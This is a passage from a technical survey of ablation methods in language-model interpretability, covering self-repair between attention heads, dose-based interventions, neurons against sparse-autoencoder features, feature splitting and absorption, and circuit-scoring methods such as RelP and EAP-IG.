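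Splitting at full stops can break a sentence at an abbreviation. One of the "sentences" in the résumé experiment is "He has a B.", which is probably the start of a degree such as B.S. Wei and colleagues' study limits each trace to 100 units, which makes units larger in longer traces. In a trace with 140 pieces, 60 units contain one piece and 40 contain two. A difference in average scores between a model that writes short traces and one that writes long traces could therefore partly reflect the size of the units.

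The rule for cutting a trace into units can also reverse the result of deleting one unit at a time. Cutting by sentence gives the room trace five units, none of which is necessary. Zhai and colleagues' rule gives it two, because it cuts before "Wait" and merges the short final sentence with the check. Neither is necessary, since each contains 180. If the trace has no blank lines, Wei and colleagues' rule makes it a single unit, which is necessary.

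Zhai and colleagues tested whether their 12-word minimum step length affected the share of steps they could cut from the end of DeepSeek-R1's MATH-500 traces. The share was stable, at 76.1%, 76.3%, 76.0% and 75.7% for minimums of 6, 12, 18 and 24 words. However, their main result for the same model and problems, also with a 12-word minimum, is 69.0%, and they don't explain the difference. They also didn't vary the other rules for splitting traces into steps or test single deletions, which are more sensitive to merging because one larger step can contain every copy of a result.

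## Ablating heads and layers singly and together

A reasoning model can restore a deleted step by writing it again, and something similar can happen inside a model while it computes a single token. When an experimenter ablates an attention head, later parts of the model receive a different residual stream. Some of them may then write more in favour of the original answer, or less against it, which is called *self-repair*. The measured drop in support for that answer is the head's contribution minus what the later parts made up, so it understates the contribution.

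Researchers have studied self-repair most closely in a task called indirect object identification. In one prompt, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, whom the model should name as "Mary". A *logit* is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The *margin* is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In GPT-2 small, three attention heads called name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much each part of the model contributed to the margin before and after ablating these heads. The fourth row below is the remainder.

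| Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Everything else, including MLP blocks | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The three name movers contributed 2.52 to the margin, but ablating them lowered it by only 0.28. The backup heads offset 1.11 of the loss, and the other 133 heads offset slightly more, as their total contribution went from negative to positive. Ablation alone would therefore give the name movers a group-as-one score about a ninth the size of their contribution.

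Merging the name movers into one unit doesn't solve the problem, because the heads that compensate for them are outside it. When Gong and colleagues ablated the eight backup heads along with the name movers, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

### From spare heads to the Hydra effect

Early studies found that most heads could be removed individually without much harm to the model. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe a 2019 experiment that ablated each of the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little. They point out that redundancy makes such results ambiguous. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues ablated GPT-2 small's name-mover heads and identified their backups.

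McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair between whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model, using prompts that asked for facts such as which sport a person played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. Its *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. Its *total effect* is the change in that logit after the layer is ablated, including the effects of any changes in later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though we might expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

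In the examples McGrath and colleagues traced, ablating one attention layer caused a later one to contribute more. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. The researchers called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads, and noted that it was usually partial. It occurred even though the model was trained without *dropout*, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training and could have taught the model to work without them.

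### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

Conditional Co-Ablation, or CoAx, is a method for finding heads that matter only when others are missing. It starts with a set S of heads that the analyst already considers important, here the three name movers. It ablates every other head alone and measures the change in the model's output. Then it ablates all of S and, with those heads still missing, ablates every other head again. The score of head u is the growth in its effect:

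$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}\left(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\right)$$

Here z is the list of logits when the heads in its subscript are ablated. The function ℰ measures the size of a change in logits by its variance across tokens, weighted by each token's original probability and averaged over prompts.

Gong and colleagues prove that no score for single heads can do this reliably if it uses only the intact model. Suppose the name movers supply a signal q, which is 1 when they are present and 0 otherwise. A backup with activity a adds (1 − q)a to that signal. While q is 1, changing a has no effect, so the backup looks exactly like an irrelevant head. Once q is 0, the whole signal depends on a. The change in a head's effect on the logits equals the sum of all its interactions with the heads in S, and CoAx captures this sum without testing each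 combination.

The table shows how well different rankings recovered the eight known backups from the 141 heads outside S. An AUROC of 0.5 is again no better than chance. The counts are averages over four sets of prompts.

| Ranking by | AUROC | Backups in top 8 | Backups in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | 0.603 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect once the name movers are gone | 0.758 | 1 | 3 |
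| Growth in effect (CoAx) | 0.941 | 4 | 6.2 |
| Effect afterwards divided by effect before | 0.984 | 5.75 | 8 |

Among the scores based on the intact model, the best used gradients and reached 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers helps, but it also picks out heads that were important all along. Subtracting each head's effect before the removal filters out most of those. Even so, half of CoAx's top eight heads were not known backups.

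Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by ablating name movers, so CoAx's score on this test partly reflects that it repeats their procedure. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to choose a second set of five likely backups, based on where heads attended and what they copied. CoAx scored 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

The result depends heavily on which heads the analyst puts in S. Adding one unrelated head to the name movers lowered the AUROC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Sets of three wrong heads, chosen to match the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused, gave an AUROC of about 0.40. CoAx therefore works best when the analyst already knows the main heads.

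Evidence from other tasks is weaker. Growth in effect correlated positively with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The ranking gives some information about which heads compensate, but isn't accurate enough to identify them without further tests.

### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair doesn't require any part to take over. A later part, which they call a *counterweight*, may already oppose the ablated part in the intact model. When the ablated part's signal disappears, some of that opposition disappears too, so the outcome falls less than expected.

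A single ablation can't distinguish a part that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied a part's activity gradually. They used pairs of statements that differed in one fact, so that one was true and the other false, and asked a model to judge them. If a neuron's activity is a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner, they set it to

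$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[a(x')-a(x)\right]$$

We call λ the *dose*. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activity unchanged, 0 removes the difference in its activity between the two statements, and −1 replaces its activity with its activity on the partner statement. Ordinary ablations also set a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. For example, replacing a neuron's activity with zero can amount to a different dose for every pair.

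In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the true-or-false verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the dose to these neurons and measured how much each later part r contributed to the correct verdict. They found that the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The intercept, own, is what the part contributes independently of the main neurons, and the slope, γ, is how strongly it responds to them. For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, the average intercept is −1.79 and the slope is −1.16. The neuron therefore contributes −2.95 in the intact model and −1.79 at a dose of 0. Removing the main signal makes this neuron 1.16 less harmful to the verdict, a change that researchers running an ablation study could record as repair.

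Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had negative slopes, making them counterweights, and 16 had positive slopes, reinforcing the main signal. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variance at two held-out doses. But the held-out doses lay between the fitted ones, and a curve predicted them better than a straight line. The experiment is good evidence that the response is smooth, but weaker evidence that it is exactly linear.

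Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, varying the dose to two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten later heads they studied followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 7 in layer 10 had a slope of −0.89, seven times as large as the next largest. Earlier research found that this head lowers the logit of whichever token the model currently predicts. Head 7 is among the "other 133 heads" in the first table and probably accounts for part of their change from negative to positive.

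These results fit Gong and colleagues' data in one respect. When they weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the average loss from ablating a backup rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, with no sign of an abrupt change.

But the backups as a group were already adding 0.57 to the margin before the ablation, so reduced opposition can't explain their response. A negative slope means only that a part contributes more as the main signal weakens. A head can do this either by opposing the answer less or by supporting it more. The word "counterweight" fits well only in the first case, although Ahmad and colleagues apply it to both.

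The two studies also disagree about individual heads. Gong and colleagues use head 6 in layer 10 as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no measurable slope for the same head in their main analysis, but they altered two name movers and measured total rather than direct effects, so both results could be correct.

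Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured reduced opposition and increased support in the same experiment. They ablated heads that retrieve the correct name and split the resulting harm H, the fall in the margin, into four parts:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

D is the direct contribution of the ablated heads. R is the reduction in suppression by heads known to suppress the favoured token, and B is the net change in the contributions of all the remaining heads and MLP blocks. N comes from the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 of the lost margin. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32, the other heads and blocks for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14.

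Both explanations therefore seem partly right, though the 0.51 doesn't measure only backup. It includes MLP blocks, some of which may also be suppressing the answer less, as McGrath and colleagues observed.

The amount of repair also depended on the model's size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after ablations that removed 0.5 of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55, so its margin ended slightly higher than before. The 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12. Someone comparing ordinary ablation scores could conclude that these heads did nothing in the small model and a lot in the large one, even though they had directly contributed the same amount in both.

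### Low scores without any repair

A low score for a single ablation doesn't show that repair took place. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this with a model in which no part responds to the loss of another. In its simplest version, two parts called carriers each write a number, and the model answers "yes" if the sum is positive and "no" if it is negative. Both carriers write 1 on input A, for a sum of 2, and −0.5 on input B, for a sum of −1.

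| Change while the model processes input B | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | no |
| copy one carrier's activity from input A | 0.5 | yes |
| ablate one carrier | −0.5 | no |
| ablate both carriers | 0 | undefined |

Activation patching, which here means copying either carrier's activity from input A into the run on input B, flips the answer, but ablating either carrier does not. Patching raises the sum by the difference between the carrier's values on the two inputs, 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. Ablation only removes the carrier's value on input B, −0.5, so the sum rises by 0.5. The sizes of these two changes needn't be related, so a part can look decisive in one test and dispensable in the other.

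With exactly two carriers, ablating both leaves the sum at the boundary between the answers. With three carriers and a constant of 0.5 that keeps the sum for input B at −1, ablating all three gives 0.5 and flips the answer. The carriers look redundant because no single ablation changes the answer. But each ablation removes exactly that carrier's contribution from the sum, so the carriers interact only in their effect on the answer.

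To show repair, an experimenter has to check whether later parts changed their outputs and whether that change protected the outcome. Gong and colleagues checked both. After ablating the name movers, they held the eight backups at their original outputs, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. This is much stronger evidence of repair than the name movers' low ablation score.

Khemais also trained small transformers to look up a value from a key. A marker indicated whether the key was plain or coded. In one network, ablating a single head made the model decode plain keys by mistake on 93% of the test inputs, while it still handled coded keys correctly 96% of the time. Ablating the same head together with the MLP block in its layer instead made the model read coded keys as plain on 98% of the test inputs, while it almost always handled plain keys correctly.

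The head appears necessary for plain keys when it is ablated alone, but when it is ablated together with the MLP block, the pair appears necessary for coded keys. This reversal occurred in only one of five networks, but it shows that enlarging a unit can change the kind of error as well as the error's size. This is partly because ablating the head also changes the input to the MLP block, so the two don't contribute independently.

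### Removing a shared direction

Redundancy can also spread one feature over so many units that ablating any one of them has almost no effect. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, built a language model with 125 million parameters in which a quarter of each MLP block consists of units with an explicit logical form. Each pair of these units takes two values between 0 and 1, A and B, and computes "A and B" as AB and "A and not B" as A(1 − B). One pair in the first layer distinguishes common function words, such as "the", from content words, such as "Nintendo".

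Removing this pair's output, or reversing its B value, changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). Oskin then edited the first layer's output to remove the whole direction that separates function words from content words, which took away the contributions of every unit that wrote along it. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same length. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

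The single-unit test would suggest that the model hardly uses the distinction, while the direction test suggests that it does. The figure of 148 compares the direction with a random one, not with the single unit. Removing one random direction out of 768 may have very little effect, so the ratio doesn't show how large the loss was in absolute terms.

Oskin also ablated the logical units in whole layers. Removing them one layer at a time raised the loss by amounts that added up to about 3.5 nats, but removing them from all 12 layers together raised it by 5.16. Ablating the first layer alone raised it by 2.23, so the other 11 added about 1.3 when ablated separately and 2.9 when ablated together after the first was gone. The larger joint effect looks like redundancy between layers.

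But when Oskin removed an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary units from each layer, the loss was 4.63 nats. Most of the damage from the joint ablation could therefore come from removing so many units at once, regardless of their function. The gap between the logical and ordinary units was much larger early in training, at 3.20 against 1.11. Joint ablation can reveal redundancy that single ablations miss, but a large group needs a control group of the same size, as the later section on testing conclusions explains.

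The way researchers select a group can also make its members look more dependent on each other than they are. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes sets of heads whose joint removal raised the probability of a target outcome above 0.5. In the 50 sets with at least two heads, removing one head alone never did this, and leaving a single head out of the set undid the effect for 4,484 of the 4,600 heads tested. The search made this second result almost inevitable, because it had dropped heads from each set until losing one more would bring the probability down to 0.5 or below. The result is therefore not good evidence of strong synergy.

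## Ablating neurons or learned features

Attention heads and layers each do several jobs, so researchers who want finer explanations look inside the MLP blocks. Many have believed that single neurons are poor units because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes the usual explanation, *superposition*, in which a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Ablating one neuron would then disturb many concepts a little without fully removing any.

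Huang and colleagues' tests of GPT-4's neuron descriptions fit this view. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose descriptions GPT-4 itself had scored highest. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the text its description covered, and the description covered 50% of the text the neuron responded to. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, did not fire on "Thursday" in a test sentence but fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. These mismatches could be due to poor descriptions, though, since a neuron might have a single role that GPT-4 failed to describe.

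Researchers intended learned features to be better units than neurons. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by how active that feature is. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and limits how many features are active or how strongly they activate. The full set of features is called the *dictionary*, and researchers choose its size before training.

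### Two places to measure an MLP block

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that part of the case against neurons depended on where researchers had measured them. In Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP block works like this:

> 4,096 numbers from the residual stream → 14,336 neuron activities → final projection → 4,096 output numbers → back to the residual stream

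Earlier comparisons with learned features used the output numbers as units. Arora and colleagues instead used the neuron activities before the final projection. They think these activities work better because they form a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that the network's design favours.

The result of an MLP block depends on the choice of axes because the block transforms each neuron's value separately. In a simplified block that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, two neurons with values of 3 and −3 become 3 and 0. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates of 0 and about −4.2, and the same rule would give 0 for both. This gives training a reason to line up useful quantities with single neurons. The block's output has no such special axes. Later parts of the model read it through weighted sums, so we could rotate its axes and adjust the weights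 without changing what the model does.

The final projection also spreads each neuron's effect over the output numbers, so an analyst who counts outputs may need thousands of units to capture the effect of one neuron.

### The effect of the unit and the effect of the scoring method

Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The outcome v was the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the incorrect one. They scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, kept the highest-scoring units as a circuit C, and replaced all the others with their average activity. On 40 new pairs, they then measured

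$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{v(C) - v(\varnothing)}{v(N) - v(\varnothing)}$$

A value of 1 means the circuit is enough to reproduce the model's full preference for the correct verb. To test whether the circuit was also needed, they ablated only the circuit and checked that the same ratio fell to about 0.

They changed the unit and the scoring method separately, so we can tell the two effects apart.

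| Change | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| from MLP outputs to neurons | scoring by integrated gradients | circuits about 100 times smaller, but still somewhat larger than those made of learned features |
| from integrated gradients to RelP | neurons as units | near-perfect faithfulness with about 200 neurons, on a par with learned features |

*Integrated gradients* moves a unit's activity in steps from its value on the altered sentence to its value on the original. It averages the slope of the outcome over those steps, ten in this study, and multiplies the average by the total change in activity. RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one slope, which it takes from a simplified copy of the model:

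$$\text{RelP}_u = \left[a_u(x) - a_u(x')\right]\frac{\partial v_{\text{simplified}}}{\partial a_u}$$

Here a is the activity of unit u, x is the original sentence and x′ is the altered one. The simplified copy fixes some quantities at their values for x, including the attention weights and the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream.

A neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream. If they are 3 and 2, the product is 6, and setting either to zero loses all 6. The two losses add up to 12 because leave-one-out scores double count any synergy. Multiplying each number by the product's slope with respect to it also gives 12 in total. RelP halves the slopes, so each number gets a score of 3, which is its Shapley value.

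*RelP* (2025) tested the method on the Mary and John task in eight models. The method's scores were closer to activation patching results than an older gradient method's scores were, particularly for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

Arora and colleagues used RelP only to choose the neurons and measured faithfulness in the original model. A circuit of about 200 neurons was therefore already enough, even though integrated gradients had failed to find it. The earlier belief that neuron circuits had to be large thus came from both an unsuitable unit and an inaccurate search.

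The figure of 200 also depends on the choice of unit, because a neuron is counted separately at each token position. In a larger circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries, one neuron in layer 19 appears at three positions and counts as three units.

Neurons also kept their advantage over MLP outputs in two Gemma 2 models, and in Llama when Arora and colleagues replaced ablated activity with zeros instead of averages. However, each sentence in these experiments follows one of four simple templates. The next section discusses whether such circuits are specific to their task.

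A small circuit can still be hard to understand. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". Arora and colleagues say that such circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily and that researchers need principled ways to cluster them, but clustering again requires choosing a partition.

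### Learned features that copy neurons

A *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output using a few active features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many of these features are near-copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these *neuron features* accounted for 58% of feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest.

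They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. With dictionaries of about 32,000 features, about 9,800 features appeared in both, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both, and roughly half were neuron features. An analyst who ablates one of the other 98% is testing a feature that might not have appeared if training had started from different random values.

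Neuron features also had large causal effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the neuron features that matched a known set of arithmetic neurons lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

This evidence supports neurons only under certain conditions. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat a neuron's positive and negative activity as two units, which makes sense because the two can be very different. For example, one neuron in Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Shabalin and Piotrowski also keep only the strongest activity. At their highest activity, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but over their full range they responded to a wider mix of things.

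Running the model on only the strongest neurons worked badly until Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear correction to the output. With the correction, the model's predictions were closer to its original predictions than with a transcoder, even though the transcoder reproduced the MLP output more accurately.

Single neurons also fail to isolate some fine-grained concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to specific two-word phrases. The best-matching transcoder feature fired most strongly on the right phrase in 76% of cases, while neurons almost never did. In another example, Gemma 3 4B represented "red" with three neurons that also responded to other things, and transcoder features combined neurons into units that represented the colour more cleanly. For concepts like these, ablating a single neuron would remove only part of the concept and also affect others.

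### How a larger dictionary divides a score

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether learned features could be the natural units of a model. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Several findings suggest that sparse autoencoders don't produce such a set.

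In *feature splitting*, a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. An earlier study found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded text.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects an ablation score. Suppose a test set has 100 base64 tokens, and ablating the single feature lowers the outcome by 6 on each. In the larger dictionary, exactly one of the three new features fires on each token, and ablating it also lowers the outcome by 6 on that token.

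| Feature | Tokens on which it fires | Drop on those tokens | Average drop over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| base64 (small dictionary) | 100 | 6 | 6 |
| letters | 60 | 6 | 3.6 |
| digits | 25 | 6 | 1.5 |
| encoded text | 15 | 6 | 0.9 |

If an unrelated feature for email attachments has an average drop of 4, it ranks below base64 in the small dictionary but above all three replacements in the large one. An analyst who keeps only features with scores above 2 would discard the digits and encoded text features, losing 40% of the base64 effect. These differences arise even though the model is the same and the three features don't interact, since no two fire on the same token.

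Ablating all three features together restores the score of 6. Averaging each feature's effect over only the tokens where it fires also gives 6, but then a feature that fires once can rank as high as one that fires constantly. Analysts who compare dictionaries of different sizes therefore need to state which average they used.

### Features with silent exceptions

Splitting does little harm if the analyst can find all the pieces. Chanin and colleagues found two features for words starting with L, one for capitals and one for lower case, which are easy to recognise and add together. They also found a more troublesome kind of splitting, *feature absorption*, in which a feature seems to represent a general concept but fails to fire on some examples because more specific features fire instead.

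When Gemma 2 2B was asked for the first letters of words, one learned feature fired on most words starting with S but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of spelling information.

On this word, ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction and repeated the ablation, it no longer had a significant effect, so the spelling information inside the "short" feature had caused the original effect. An analyst who tested only the "starts with S" feature would have measured no effect, because that feature was already off, and might have concluded that the model wasn't using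 the first letter.

The limit on feature activity explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the model's activity on the word "short" is their sum. Two separate features would each need an activity of 1, for a total of 2, while one feature pointing along the diagonal could reconstruct the same point with an activity of about 1.41. Since "short" always starts with S, training can reduce total activity by merging the two directions into one feature for that word and switching the general "starts with S" feature off.

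Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which one concept occurred only alongside another. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts only cases where one absorbing feature has a much larger effect than all the others, so it probably underestimates absorption.

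### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one, a method they call *SAE stitching*. If adding a feature improves the reconstruction, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They then use the new feature to replace the most similar features in the smaller dictionary.

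"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight dictionaries of features trained on GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. The dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", which was among 657 features with no close match in the 768-feature dictionary. The smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete. An analyst using the 768-feature dictionary couldn't give "make sure" a score, however carefully they ran the ablations, because no unit represented it.

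Larger dictionaries have a different weakness. They can combine several properties into one feature, which hides which property matters. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a dictionary with six features can represent three colours and three shapes separately, so a blue square activates two features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can give each combination its own, so a blue square activates only one. If the model has to name the colour, ablating "blue" would ruin the answer and ablating "square" would have no effect. Ablating "blue square" would also ruin the answer, but wouldn't show whether the colour or the shape was responsible.

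To test whether real features combine simpler ones in this way, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, a sparse autoencoder that uses the feature directions of another sparse autoencoder as its training data. It broke down 49,152 features into combinations of 2,304 parts, with about four active per feature. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included scientists, Germany and famous people. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

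This is good evidence that many features have interpretable parts, but it doesn't show that those parts are the model's basic units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the feature directions. It is also a sparse autoencoder, so the parts it finds may have been split or merged for the same reasons as the original features.

### Do atomic features exist?

Two theories from 2026 reach different conclusions about what larger dictionaries will find. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy if training penalises their total activity. One condition rules out hierarchies, such as a "dog" feature together with a "labrador" feature that fires only when "dog" does. Let z be the activity of the labrador feature on an example, z̄ its average over all examples, and θ the angle between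 the two features' directions. For this pair, Dorrell's condition becomes

$$-\cos\theta \in \left[\,\min_{\text{dog off}}\frac{z-\bar z}{\bar z},\;\; \max_{\text{dog off}}\frac{z-\bar z}{\bar z}\,\right]$$

When "dog" is off, "labrador" is always off too, so z is 0 and both ends of the range are −1. The cosine must then be 1, so the two features have the same direction. A dictionary can avoid this by replacing "dog" with one feature per breed (splitting) or by keeping a feature for "dogs other than labradors" (absorption).

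Splitting is therefore not evidence that the network lacks a general concept of dogs, because the method would split the concept either way. Dorrell also shows that with enough features, an optimal dictionary can assign a separate feature to every data point. In that case, the base64 score would be divided among features that each represent a single example.

Dorrell tested the condition on an autoencoder for GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of features on the kind of text used in training. But violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a feature for French loan words in English text fired widely on French Wikipedia. A learned feature can therefore become a different unit on unfamiliar text.

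Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds each representation from a small number of atomic features, and prove that larger dictionaries should then recover more of them, starting with the most common. The theory predicts that features in small dictionaries will persist in larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different data will share features, and that general concepts lost through splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough.

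They tested these predictions on two models that turn texts into embeddings, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With a standard statistical method that doesn't look for sparse features, the share was usually about 1% and never more than 15%.

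The third prediction also held in some cases. The table shows how often the best feature for words starting with "a" fired on words with each of three openings.

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of the general feature's function. But the larger dictionaries also allowed up to 128 features to be active at once, instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller dictionaries' limit to 128, the dip disappeared. The main cause may therefore have been the limit on active features rather than dictionary size.

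That limit probably also explains why the theories disagree. Dorrell's penalty applies to all activity, so merging "dog" and "labrador" always reduces it. Peng and colleagues set a maximum number of active features, so using a second feature adds no penalty until the dictionary reaches that maximum. Their experiments cover only embedding models, so they don't show whether the million-feature transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained would become more stable with different settings.

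Even if the theory is right, it doesn't guarantee unique ablation scores for hierarchical features. Peng and colleagues note that two dictionaries can have general and specific features that fire on exactly the same texts but point in different directions. Suppose a text about a dog contains one unit of a "pet" direction, worth 4 to the outcome, and one unit of a "dog" direction, worth 2. Another dictionary could use 1.5 units of "pet" and one unit of "dog minus half of pet", which add up to the same activity.

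| | Drop when "pet" goes | Drop when "dog" goes |
|---|---|---|
| First dictionary | 4 | 2 |
| Second dictionary | 6 | 0 |

Both "dog" features fire on the same texts, so an analyst could give them the same description and still reach opposite conclusions about whether the model uses the information that the pet is a dog.

### Useful units that are not unique

Leask and colleagues argue that learned features can be useful without being canonical, and they recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. To stop a model from writing base64, a researcher can ablate the broad feature or its three replacements together. A researcher investigating why the model gets only the digits wrong needs the narrower features. Both approaches can measure real effects, because an ablation score describes the effect of a particular intervention, which doesn't have to be the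 only reasonable one.

This defence works for claims about interventions, but it doesn't support claims that a model has exactly one feature for a concept or that a task uses a certain number of concepts, since those numbers can change with the dictionary.

A unit also has to be reliable enough for its purpose. Chanin and colleagues particularly worry about using learned features to detect bias or deception, where a feature that fails to fire could mean a missed warning. Before relying on such a feature, an analyst should check it against labelled examples, including ones where it should fire but might not. Neurons are a useful comparison because they come with the model and don't change when someone trains a new dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping around 64 of the most active neurons and counting positive and negative activity separately, since comparing learned features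 with all neurons at full range would make the features look better than they are.

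## Finding circuits: components, neurons, connections and positions

Arora and colleagues tested their circuit of about 200 neurons only on subject-verb agreement. Those tests can't show whether the model needs the same neurons for arithmetic, or whether other sentences would produce a different set of neurons.

Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that the choice of unit affects both how consistent circuits are across examples and how specific they are to a task. Circuits made of components stayed much the same from one example to the next, but ablating them harmed other tasks about as much as their own. Ablating circuits made of neurons mainly harmed their own task, but few of the same neurons recurred across examples.

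### One study with two sizes of unit

The six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the Mary and John task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. The five models were two versions of Gemma 2, two of Llama 3.2 and one of Qwen3, each with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, Li and Subramani scored every unit on 1,000 examples and used 200 others to measure the effects of ablation.

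Their main scoring method was *EAP-IG*, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which comes from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). The score of unit u is

$$\text{score}_u = \left[a_u(x') - a_u(x)\right]\times\frac{g_u(0)+g_u(1/m)+\dots+g_u(1-1/m)}{m}$$

Here x is the original prompt, x′ is an altered prompt with a different answer, z and z′ are the lists of numbers that represent these prompts before the first layer, and a is the unit's activity. The slope g(t) is how fast the log-probability of the correct answer rises with the unit's activity when the model starts from z′ + t(z − z′). Like integrated gradients, EAP-IG averages slopes, but it moves the whole prompt from z′ towards z (in this case in m = 5 steps) instead of moving one unit's activity. The older method, EAP, uses a single slope, which can be close to zero even for an important unit if the model is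 already almost certain of its answer.

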